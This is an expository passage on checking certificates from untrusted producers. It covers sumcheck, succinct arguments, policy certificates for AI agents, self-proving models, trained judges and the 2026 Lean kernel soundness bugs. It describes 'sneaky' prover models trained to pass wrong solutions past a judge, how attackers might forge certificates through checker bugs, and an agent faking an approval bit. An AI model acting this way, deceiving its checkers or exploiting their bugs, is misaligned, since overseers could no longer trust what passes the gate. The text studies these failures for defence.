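Asking the prover questions helps only if they are random, because the prover then has to commit to each answer before it learns the next question. If the checker chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down as an ordinary certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares ordinary certificates to proofs in a book, which a reader can check but cannot question.

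Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a theorem that *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) states as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that have an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer using memory of at most some fixed power of the question's length, however long it runs.

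For example, a machine might have a hundred on/off switches that change by a fixed rule, and the question is whether it ever reaches a forbidden setting. A program can answer this by storing only the current setting and a step count, but the run may take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A log of the run would be far too long to serve as a certificate for either answer. PSPACE also includes all of NP and coNP, so it covers claims that no bad case exists.

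### A sum checked with two questions

The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a checker verify a very long sum without adding it up. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 97, so both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The conversation goes as follows:

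1. The prover adds g(X, 0) = X and g(X, 1) = 3X and sends the result, 4X. The checker puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and confirms that 0 + 4 = 4.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5. If 4X was correct, g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) must be 20.
3. The prover sends 5 + 10Y, its formula for g(5, Y). The checker puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1 and confirms that 5 + 15 = 20.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, for which the formula gives 75. It then calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 70 = 75 itself and accepts.

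Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It cannot send 4X, because 0 + 4 is not 5, so it has to send a false formula, such as 5X. The checker accepts only formulas of the form a + bX, since g contains no higher powers, and two different formulas of this form agree for at most one of the 97 values of X. 4X and 5X agree only at X = 0. When the checker picks X = 5, the prover has to justify a total of 25 instead of 20, so it needs another false formula. It could send 5 + 15Y, which passes the next test because 5 + 20 = 25. But at Y = 7 this formula gives 110, which is 13 modulo 97, while the checker computes g(5, 7) as 75, so it rejects the claim.

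The false claim survives only if one of the checker's two picks is the value at which a false formula agrees with the true one. The chance is at most 1/97 in each round, so at most 2/97 in total, or about 2%. This number is called the soundness error. It would be far too high for a gate, because an attacker with 34 attempts would have a better than even chance of success.

A larger prime fixes this. With 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 97, the error falls below 10⁻¹⁸, and the arithmetic is still easy. In general, for a prime p and n variables, with no variable raised to a power higher than d, the error is at most nd/p.

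The checker's picks also have to be unpredictable. If the prover knew that the first pick would be 5, it could send 76 + 47X. This passes the first test for a claimed sum of 5, because its values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 76 and 123, which add up to 199, or 5 modulo 97. At X = 5 it gives 20 modulo 97, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in Isabelle.

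With two variables, adding the four values directly is easier than running this protocol. With a hundred variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ values to add, but the checker needs only a hundred rounds and one evaluation of g.

To apply the protocol to a list of clauses, both sides turn the clauses into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial then equals 1 for each setting that satisfies the clauses and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all settings is the number of solutions. The prover shows that there are no solutions by proving that the sum is 0. The prime has to be larger than the number of settings, since a formula with 97 solutions would also give 0 modulo 97.

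The pigeonhole formula for 11 pigeons and 10 holes has 110 variables, so the checker needs 110 rounds. Each variable occurs in 11 clauses, so its highest power in the polynomial is 11. With a prime above 2¹¹⁰, the checker accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻³⁰. The checker avoids the enormous resolution proofs that this formula requires. But the protocol does not make the prover's work any easier, and a prover that computes the sum directly has to add about 10³³ values.

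Provers can sometimes save work by exploiting the structure of a problem. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker is a program that explores all the states a system can reach, and this one represents large sets of states in compressed form as binary decision diagrams.

### Proofs of ordinary computations

Suppose a host hands a long calculation to a cloud service and wants to verify the result without repeating it. The calculation is feasible, so the service should not need astronomical resources to prove that it did the work correctly. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published an interactive proof for this situation.

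The prover and checker treat the calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The prover states the output. The checker then uses sumcheck to reduce the claim about the top layer to one about the layer below, and repeats this until only a claim about the input is left. The checker has the input, so it can test that claim itself.

This works best for circuits with few layers, because every layer adds rounds. The circuit also needs a regular layout, or the checker would have to read the whole wiring plan. For such circuits, the checker's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, according to *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the prover's time as the circuit's size multiplied by a logarithmic factor in the 2008 protocol,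 or by a constant in Justin Thaler's 2013 version.

### Reading only a few places

A probabilistically checkable proof is a written proof that the checker verifies by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Reading so little would not work with the certificates in earlier sections. The stack-trace certificate had 33 steps, and if one were wrong, a checker that read three at random would miss the error 91% of the time.

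The proof therefore has to be written so that any error affects most of it. For example, two numbers a and b can be written as a table of the 97 values of a + bX modulo 97. Tables for different pairs differ in at least 96 of the 97 places, so checking one place at random will almost certainly tell them apart. A false proof may contain tables that fit no formula of this kind, and the checker needs further tests to catch those.

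The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that every claim in NP has a proof of this kind. The proof's length is at most a fixed power of the claim's length, and the checker reads the same small number of bits however long the claim is. But the proof must be fixed before the checker chooses which bits to read. If the prover keeps the proof and only answers questions about it, it can invent each answer to suit the question. If it sends the whole proof, the checker must receive a file longer than an ordinary certificate.

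### Short certificates that rely on cryptography

Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali solved this problem in the 1990s with hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and for a good one nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The prover takes fingerprints of the pieces of its proof, then of pairs of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it sends to the checker. After that, the prover can't change the proof unnoticed. When the checker requests a piece, the prover sends it along with the fingerprints that link it to the final one, which number 20 for a proof with a million pieces.

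The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes the conversation as well. The prover replaces the checker's random pick with a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the result is again a file that anyone can check later. However, a dishonest prover can now privately try different opening messages until the hash gives a convenient pick. With an error of 2/97, this would take a few dozen tries. The designers therefore have to make the error so small that no feasible number of tries is enough.

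Such certificates are called succinct arguments, where "argument" means that the guarantee is weaker than a proof's. False claims generally have certificates that the checker would accept, so soundness depends on nobody being able to find one. If somebody broke the hash function, a succinct argument might no longer be evidence that its claim is true.

Some formats also require a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret numbers and then destroys the secrets. Anyone who kept a copy could forge certificates. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) compares SNARKs, which have very short proofs and are fast to check, with STARKs, which rely on hash functions and need no trusted setup but require more work from the prover.

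| Method | The prover's work | The checker's work | What the host also has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs for PSPACE | may grow exponentially | a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length | the prover cannot predict the random picks |
| Interactive proofs of ordinary computations | the computation, times a constant or logarithmic factor | little more than reading the input, if the circuit has few layers | the prover cannot predict the random picks |
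| Probabilistically checkable proofs | writing a long, redundant proof | reading a few bits | the proof cannot change after the checker picks |
| Succinct arguments | the computation and a large overhead | often a few milliseconds | nobody can break the cryptography or has kept secrets from the setup |

### What proving cost in 2025 and 2026

Many succinct arguments can also be zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Developers can get such proofs for ordinary programs from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes how a zkVM runs the program and records a table with one row for each clock cycle of a simulated processor. The prover then shows that each row follows from the one before, so the work of proving grows with the number of cycles.

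In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) tested 58 programs on two widely used zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1. Programs that normally run in milliseconds took between seconds and hours to execute and prove, even on a machine with a fast graphics card. Several of these programs had smaller inputs than usual because proving would otherwise have been infeasible.

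Part of the overhead arises because compilers optimise for ordinary processors rather than for proving. Replacing a division with several simpler operations made the code 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor, but made proving 40% slower on RISC Zero, because every instruction adds to the work of proving. Standard optimisation still cut proving time roughly in half, but an overhead of orders of magnitude remains.

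Proofs designed for one task take less computation. *ShadowPath* (2026) lets the holder of a digital credential prove its status without revealing which entry in a register was looked up. Preparing the data took about 25 milliseconds. Generating the proof took 2.1 seconds in the Groth16 format and 25.6 seconds in the PLONK format. Checking took under 10 milliseconds in either case, and the proofs were 484 bytes long in Groth16 and 1,352 bytes in PLONK.

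*zkSAS* (2026) applies such proofs to rules about who may use which radio frequencies, an application that more closely resembles a gate. The prototype has circuits for seven constraints on an allocation and totals about 730 lines of code. Proving time generally increased with input size, while checking time stayed fairly stable.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a SNARK framework to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model. The paper calls the process "computationally intensive", especially since the implementation ran on CPUs, and predicts that GPUs would speed it up by several orders of magnitude. Such a proof shows that the model produced a given output from a given input, but not that the output is true or safe to act on.

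### Gabbay's certificates for agents' actions

For an AI agent, a more useful claim is that a proposed action complies with a policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that agents attach a succinct argument for this claim to each consequential action. Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying code requires access to the program, but these certificates are about the action, so the agent can remain a black box.

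The operator writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns it into a polynomial that equals 0 if the policy holds and is positive if it doesn't. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice if the payee's account v matches the registered account r, and either the total t matches the order o or a manager has approved the payment (s = 1). The polynomial is

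(v − r)² + (t − o)² × (s − 1)².

If the accounts match but the total is 500, the order is for 480 and nobody has approved the difference, the result is 0 + 400 × 1 = 400, so the payment violates the policy. With approval, the result is 0. Because the differences are squared, one violation cannot cancel out another.

This last point depends on ordinary arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, 4² + 9² = 97 is equal to 0, so two equations that are wrong by 4 and by 9 would together look correct. The compiler therefore has to adapt the translation to the cryptography. Gabbay mentions proof systems that can work with whole numbers, such as Zinc, and says that a practical compiler would use more efficient encodings than the ones in his paper.

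The formulas can also describe computations with repeated steps. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover fills in a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, where each entry after the first points to the one it builds on. A table with only the entry for 2² = 4 fails, even though the equation is true, because the entry for 2¹ = 2 is missing.

The certificate identifies the policy, the compiler version, the action, and the approved checking key and parameters. It also contains the proof and the public data about the action. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. As in proof-carrying code, the trusted side determines what must be proved, since the operator fixes the policy and the compiler combines it with the action.

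The proof shows only that some private data exists that makes the polynomial 0. In the invoice example, the agent could set s to 1 if s were part of its private data. To prevent this, the host would have to supply s, or the policy would have to require a valid digital signature from the manager. Gabbay points out that a certificate cannot show that the policy was a good choice, that the compiler has no bugs or that the proof system's parameters were properly governed.

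The paper has no implementation or measurements, and it lists the overhead of proving among the open questions. For a policy as simple as this one, the receiving system could compare the numbers directly. A succinct argument is worth the overhead only if the check takes a long time or depends on data the agent's owner wants to keep private.

### Training a model to supply certificates

The provers in these protocols follow a fixed algorithm, but a neural network can also learn to act as a prover. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then usually convinces a fixed checker that the answer is correct. The model may sometimes fail, but whatever it does, the checker must reject every wrong answer except with a small probability, called the soundness error.

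They tested this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 18 and 48 is 6, and the certificate consists of the multipliers 3 and −1:

6 = 3·18 − 48

The checker confirms that 3·18 − 48 = 6 and that 6 divides both 18 and 48. Any common divisor of 18 and 48 must also divide 3·18 − 48, so none can be larger than 6. This checker uses no randomness, and its soundness error is 0.

Amit and colleagues used three methods to train a small language model (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. In transcript learning, the model imitates example answers with valid certificates. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own certificates, and training reinforces those that the checker accepts. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also show intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard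 way to find the multipliers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was right most often, but two in a thousand of its answers were wrong, and its user cannot tell which. After plain transcript learning, 38.5% of the answers were correct but failed the check, so a gate would refuse them.

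Showing the models the intermediate steps helped most, and those runs took about 75 minutes each, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month. The models also certified some pairs that need more steps than the examples had shown, so they had learned more than how to reproduce Euclid's algorithm up to that number of steps.

This is a toy problem, since Euclid's algorithm finds the answer and the multipliers without any training. Each model also learned only one task. Amit and colleagues say that others have since widely adopted a version of their feedback method, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and used it on full-sized language models. The checker supplies the reward in such training, but a user who wants a guarantee about a particular answer still has to run a sound checker on that answer.

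### When the judge is also a trained model

Many claims have no formal definition of correctness for a fixed checker to use. An alternative is to train a second model to judge them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with written solutions to school mathematics problems.

A large model acted as the prover and a smaller one as the judge. In each round, the judge first trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The judge learned from these solutions in the next round.

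Kirchner and colleagues required only that the judge rarely accept incorrect solutions from a limited set of attacks, not that it be perfectly sound. To measure this, they trained new sneaky provers against the finished judges. After the first round, a judge with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all of these attacks for the full 8,000 training steps they lasted. A judge with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the last of the five rounds.

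The judge could be too large or too small. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. A judge with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable.

The method made solutions easier for people to check than training only for correctness did. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct, but the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The contractors also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. All the results come from one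 set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

A gate needs to stay reliable as the producer improves. A sound checker for greatest common divisors does, because it rejects every wrong answer, even from a prover with unlimited computing power. The trained judge has been tested only against the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried, which they call "far from complete". A more capable prover, or the same one with more training, might find a wrong solution that the judge accepts. A trained judge is safer on the producer's side of the gate, where it can discard weak proposals before they reach the checker and its mistakes only waste time.

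Later work has extended the idea without removing this limitation. According to Amit and colleagues, follow-up research has studied zero-knowledge versions and trained judges that question several provers. One of these follow-ups, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), notes that a related approach by Gross and colleagues gets stronger guarantees by examining a model's internal workings, but does not yet scale to problems and models as large as those the paper studies.

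## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A gate depends on the soundness of its checker, but checkers are programs and have bugs. The risk is greatest in the proof kernels of proof assistants, which have to check proofs on any subject. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A single bug that lets a producer prove "False", a statement that cannot be true, therefore lets it prove that any program is safe, even one unrelated to the feature that contained the bug.

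### Two ways to build a proof kernel

The LCF design, which Isabelle uses, is named after a proof assistant of the 1970s. A theorem is a special kind of value in a programming language, and the language lets only a few trusted functions create one. One of them might take the theorems "A" and "if A, then B" and return the theorem "B". Other code, such as a program that searches for proofs, can call these functions in any order, but bugs in that code can't produce a false theorem. The system doesn't have to keep the proof, since the theorem value could only have come from valid steps.

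In the other design, the search program writes out the whole proof as data, and a separate program checks it afterwards. This is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Lean and Rocq broadly follow it. Peano Lab does too, partly because people can print and store such proofs, damage them on purpose to test the checker, and recheck them later.

The second design suits a gate better. A producer can send a proof to another machine as a file, but an LCF theorem value is meaningful only inside the process that created it, so the host would have to run the producer's code. Stored proofs also let the host recheck every certificate it has already accepted if someone finds a bug in the checker. But neither design is automatically sound, as Peano Lab points out. A mistake in a trusted function or in the separate checker can let a false theorem through.

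Both designs also depend on keeping the producer's code away from the proof kernel's memory. In Rocq, people build proofs with small programs called tactics. According to a reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, tactics have never been part of the trusted computing base and may contain bugs as long as they don't corrupt memory. The same person admits that a Rocq user can corrupt memory, "at which points all bets are off".

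Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Such a program shares a process with the proof kernel, and a malicious one can get a bad proof accepted in several crude ways. The release notes of Lean (2026) therefore recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs with a separate tool called comparator, which works from a plain data export of the proof.

### What the extra code is for

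Appel and colleagues built a checker for proof-carrying code with a trusted computing base of under 2,700 lines, including the rules of the logic and the safety policy. One checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 350 lines long. Every step in a Metamath proof substitutes expressions into an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker carries out the substitution, compares the outcome with the claimed result, and enforces a few restrictions on variables.

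The official proof kernels of Lean and Rocq are many times larger than that. Much of the extra code makes proofs shorter or faster to check. To prove that 17 × 23 = 391 in Metamath, the producer has to write out the multiplication as a chain of theorems about digits. Lean's proof kernel does the multiplication itself, using GMP, a widely used library for large whole numbers. Rocq can also run calculations on a built-in virtual machine or as compiled machine code, and a Rocq user has to trust both. A Lean proof can use compiled code outside the proof kernel for a calculation. According to Lean's manual, the list of axioms behind the theorem then includes Lean.trustCompiler, so a host can spot such proofs and refuse them.

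Lean and Rocq also have built-in inductive types, which are data types defined by how their values are built. A list, for instance, is either empty or an element followed by a list. Lean's proof kernel checks that each declaration of an inductive type makes sense and generates the rules for reasoning about the type. A declaration can also nest the new type inside another, as in a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. In Metamath's main library, someone would have to construct such trees out of sets and prove the rules from the axioms.

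Built-in calculation lets a short certificate trigger an enormous amount of computation. Until August 2026, a compact proof could make Lean's proof kernel compute a number that filled many gigabytes. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, it now rejects numbers above 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. Another limit, on how deeply calculations can nest, used to depend on the machine's memory, so a proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. Lean replaced it with a fixed setting in version 4.33.0. These problems don't threaten a gate's soundness, but producers need to be able to predict what the host will accept.

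### The soundness bugs of 2026

Users of Rocq had been finding about one soundness bug a year. In early 2026 the researcher Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for more and found seven. The number of known bugs depends on how hard people look as well as on how many there are, so the increase doesn't mean that Rocq had become worse. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in March that the same effort had not got Lean's official proof kernel to accept a false theorem.

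In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's handling of nested inductive types.

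On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it. In the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura says that the developers had a fix within an hour and that the problem was a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, found with the company's internal models, and Lean's developers fixed them in August in version 4.33.1. They released fixes for eight soundness bugs within a month. AI models helped find at least five of them.

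| Version and date | Where the bug was | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | opaque definitions, whose contents are hidden from other proofs | comparator not affected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | nested inductive types | comparator affected |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | the module system, which divides a project into files | comparator not affected |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | universe levels, which rank types to prevent paradoxes | comparator affected |
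| 4.33.0, 10 August | names that the proof kernel makes up for nested inductive types | comparator not affected |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | the memory of which expressions are equal | the independent checker nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | the test of whether an expression is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | memory management in the Lean runtime | proof kernels that don't use this runtime not affected |

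These bugs matter little to a mathematician who checks only their own work. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the one behind the Collatz "disproof", because an earlier stage of Lean catches the faulty declaration. The three that Selsam reported also need deliberately constructed input. According to Lean's notes for 4.34.0, they matter when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source.

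In a gate, however, every certificate comes from an untrusted source. An attacker can try a million forgeries, and although one can succeed only if the checker is unsound, AI models have made the search much easier. Fixing a bug quickly also doesn't undo what the checker accepted before the fix. Kumar's file was public for three days before Gopinathan's report, so a host that had relied on the official proof kernel would have needed to recheck what it admitted during those days, and perhaps before them, since someone else might have found the bug first.

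### Whether a small checker is enough

A smaller checker would have avoided some of these bugs, because a program can't mishandle nested inductive types, universe levels or a module system if it doesn't support them. But proof kernels can grow over time. Lean 4, officially released in 2023, came with several extensions to the proof kernel, according to lecture slides by Broekhoff (2025).

The bug in memory management could have affected any proof kernel running on the same runtime, even a tiny one. The GMP library poses a similar risk, because versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean accept something false. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August. The proof kernel's line count includes neither the runtime nor GMP. The 350-line Metamath checker depends on the Python interpreter in the same way.

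Short, separate rules don't guarantee correctness either, as the bugs that Cai and colleagues found in BCF's checker show.

Extra code can make a checker safer. Lean's proof kernel used to install the rules it generated for a new inductive type without checking them. Version 4.33.1 added a check that these rules have the right form. This check can catch mistakes in the code that generates the rules before anyone uses them in a proof. It makes the kernel longer, but the generating code, which is one of the kernel's more complicated parts, no longer has to be perfect.

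Limiting what certificates can contain may be more useful for a gate. Proofs about a packet filter deal with addresses and lengths, and don't need new data types. A host that uses Lean could refuse any certificate that declares an inductive type, which would have blocked exploits of at least the two bugs in nested types. Some valid proofs would become longer, and others might no longer fit the format, but the host could add this restriction without writing a new checker.

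### Adding a second checker

A host can also require two checkers to accept each certificate. If either is sound, no false claim gets through, and a bug in the other can only cause a wrong rejection. Adding the second checker may reduce completeness, since the gate now rejects any certificate that either checker rejects.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends this approach on the grounds that a bug in one version of Lean's proof kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The record of 2026 is less reassuring. The best-known alternative, nanoda, is an independent implementation that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It rejected the false proofs based on the memory of equal expressions, and the runtime bug did not affect it, but it accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions.

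Sometimes the two programs share code or at least a design. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean itself, and its treatment of inductive types is ported from the official checker, so it also had the nested-type bug. But Lean's developers believe it did not have the bug in the test for propositions, which nanoda missed.

Kumar's "disproof" passed both the official proof kernel and a week-old version of nanoda because the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel failed to check, but it had a bug in how it handled projections, which extract one field from a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the latest version of nanoda no longer had it.

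This case shows why multiplying two checkers' failure rates is misleading. If each wrongly accepted one in a thousand false proofs, independently and at random, both would accept one in a million. But the producer chooses the proof and can include a trick for each checker, so the pair fails if any single proof can fool both. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 warn of this and advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

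Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official proof kernel, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs, which would explain the timing. If Breitner is right, other checkers probably have bugs that the same models could find.

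De Moura concluded that a second checker still works, because defeating this pair took two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both. This seems right but incomplete. A second checker makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how different the two programs are and how much effort people have put into attacking each.

The Lean Kernel Arena gives a rough idea of how many alternative checkers exist. It runs checkers on a shared set of tests, including valid proofs they should accept and invalid ones they should reject. In late November 2026 its ranking had at least 14 entries, written in Rust, Lean, x86 assembly and other languages. Some are variants of each other, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, so there are fewer independent programs than entries.

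One checker outside that group, kiota, avoids some of the shared assumptions. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes it as a new program, not a modified copy of nanoda. An exported Lean proof includes some facts about each inductive type, and kiota recomputes them instead of trusting the file. It gave no wrong answers on the tests, but it gave no answer on five of the 247 that have a required result, including a large proof about fluid equations that it should have accepted. For a gate, giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, but the tests can only include tricks that somebody has already thought of.

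### Checkers that come with a soundness proof

Testing and comparison can expose bugs in a checker, but showing that none are left would take a proof. For Lean, such a proof must show that the logic never leads to a contradiction and that the checker follows the logic.

Mathematicians have an intended interpretation of Lean's logic in set theory, but as of January 2026 nobody had formalised the proof that the logic is sound, according to the talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). The Lean4Lean project is working on both the soundness of the logic and the correctness of a checker, and combines a checker with a formal description of the logic. Its checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can handle all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. So far the project has proved parts of the checker correct and found a soundness bug in the process.

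By November two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib organisations in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Kernel Arena lists times of 17 minutes for con-leche, just under 10 for con-ron, and 16 for nanoda, which has no such proof. Other unverified checkers are much faster, such as nano-lean, which took 63 seconds.

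A soundness proof also needs a checker and relies on axioms of its own. One of the Arena's test files is named con-leche and presumably contains the con-leche checker's code and proofs. Kiota accepted the file in under three minutes. Such cross-checking makes the argument less circular, because if a bug led the first program to wrongly accept con-leche's soundness proof, the other programs would accept it only if they had a similar bug.

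### A certificate of 17 million lines

The statement by the Lean and Mathlib organisations was about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. No human could read all of it, so confidence in the result depended on the checkers.

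Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College proposed for any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. They are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Only the last concerns the checker's soundness. To answer it, people ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

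Nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads. Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 modules, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). On 22 November the official proof kernel was still checking the full export, though every module had already compiled. The joint statement also lists con-leche and con-ron among the checkers used. For checker bugs to have let a false proof through, all of these programs, including two with soundness proofs, would have had to wrongly accept the same file. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

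Human reviewers would have struggled to give this much confidence, even in a far shorter proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" that the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

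The checks on Alpöge's proof took a day or more and the attention of many experts, which is too much to repeat for every program a host admits. But the certificates a gate handles are usually far smaller. Most of BCF's take microseconds to check, so a second or third checker would add very little time once somebody had written it.

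## Replacing or extending the checker with a proof

A host may also want to change its checker, perhaps to use a faster one or to add rules that shorten certificates. Every new rule could contain a bug, so the conservative default is to keep the current checker. The relaxation is permission to use the new one. The certificate is a proof, which the current checker must accept, that the new checker accepts nothing that the original rules exclude.

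### New symbols that prove nothing new

Logicians study a simpler version of this problem, in which someone adds new symbols to a theory along with axioms about them. The result is a conservative extension if every theorem that uses only the old symbols already had a proof from the old axioms.

For example, we can add the symbol "double" to arithmetic, with the axiom double(x) = x + x. Any proof that uses the new symbol still works if we replace double(x) with x + x, so the axiom doesn't let us prove anything new about addition. The variables Cook added to his pigeonhole proof are conservative in the same way.

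Some axioms look like definitions but are not conservative. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives the example f(x) = 1 + f(x). This implies f(0) = 1 + f(0), which contradicts the arithmetic theorem that no number equals itself plus one. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always finishes. The user names a quantity that shrinks with every recursive call, such as the length of a list being searched. No such quantity exists for f, because f calls itself with the same input.

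Higher-order logic, which the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL4 use, has a similar rule for new types. The user picks a set of existing values, and the system adds an axiom that the new type's values correspond one to one to the set's members. Every type in this logic has at least one value, so an empty set would make the theory contradictory. If the set were "natural numbers below 0", for example, the axiom would imply that such a number exists. The proof kernel therefore requires a theorem that the set is not empty. For "natural numbers below 3", it is enough to prove that 0 is below 3.

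### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa applies this idea to the checker. Davis modelled it on ACL2, a large prover used to verify hardware and software. Davis's *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009) lists 17 releases of ACL2 between 1998 and 2009 that fixed errors in its reasoning. Milawa's trusted core has only 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 define a proof checker called Level 1, and the rest handle definitions, theorems and requests to replace the checker.

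Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", a proof needs three lines:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not A, or A. A basic rule allows this for every A.
3. B or A. Another basic rule combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C", and here C is A.

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Before Milawa switches to Level 2, the user has to prove what Davis calls its fidelity:

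For every proof that Level 2 accepts, there is a proof of the same conclusion that Level 1 accepts.

To prove this, Davis wrote a function for each shortcut that produces the missing Level 1 steps. For the swap, the function takes a proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proved that the output is always a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. Anyone could therefore expand a Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof by replacing the shortcuts one at a time. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to do so, because it is enough to know that the longer proof exists.

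The replacement then takes four steps:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
2. The user submits a proof of the new checker's fidelity.
3. The current checker examines that proof.
4. If it accepts, Milawa uses the new checker from then on.

Fidelity doesn't require the new checker to accept everything the old one did. Davis and Myreen note that a checker rejecting every proof would be safe to install, though useless.

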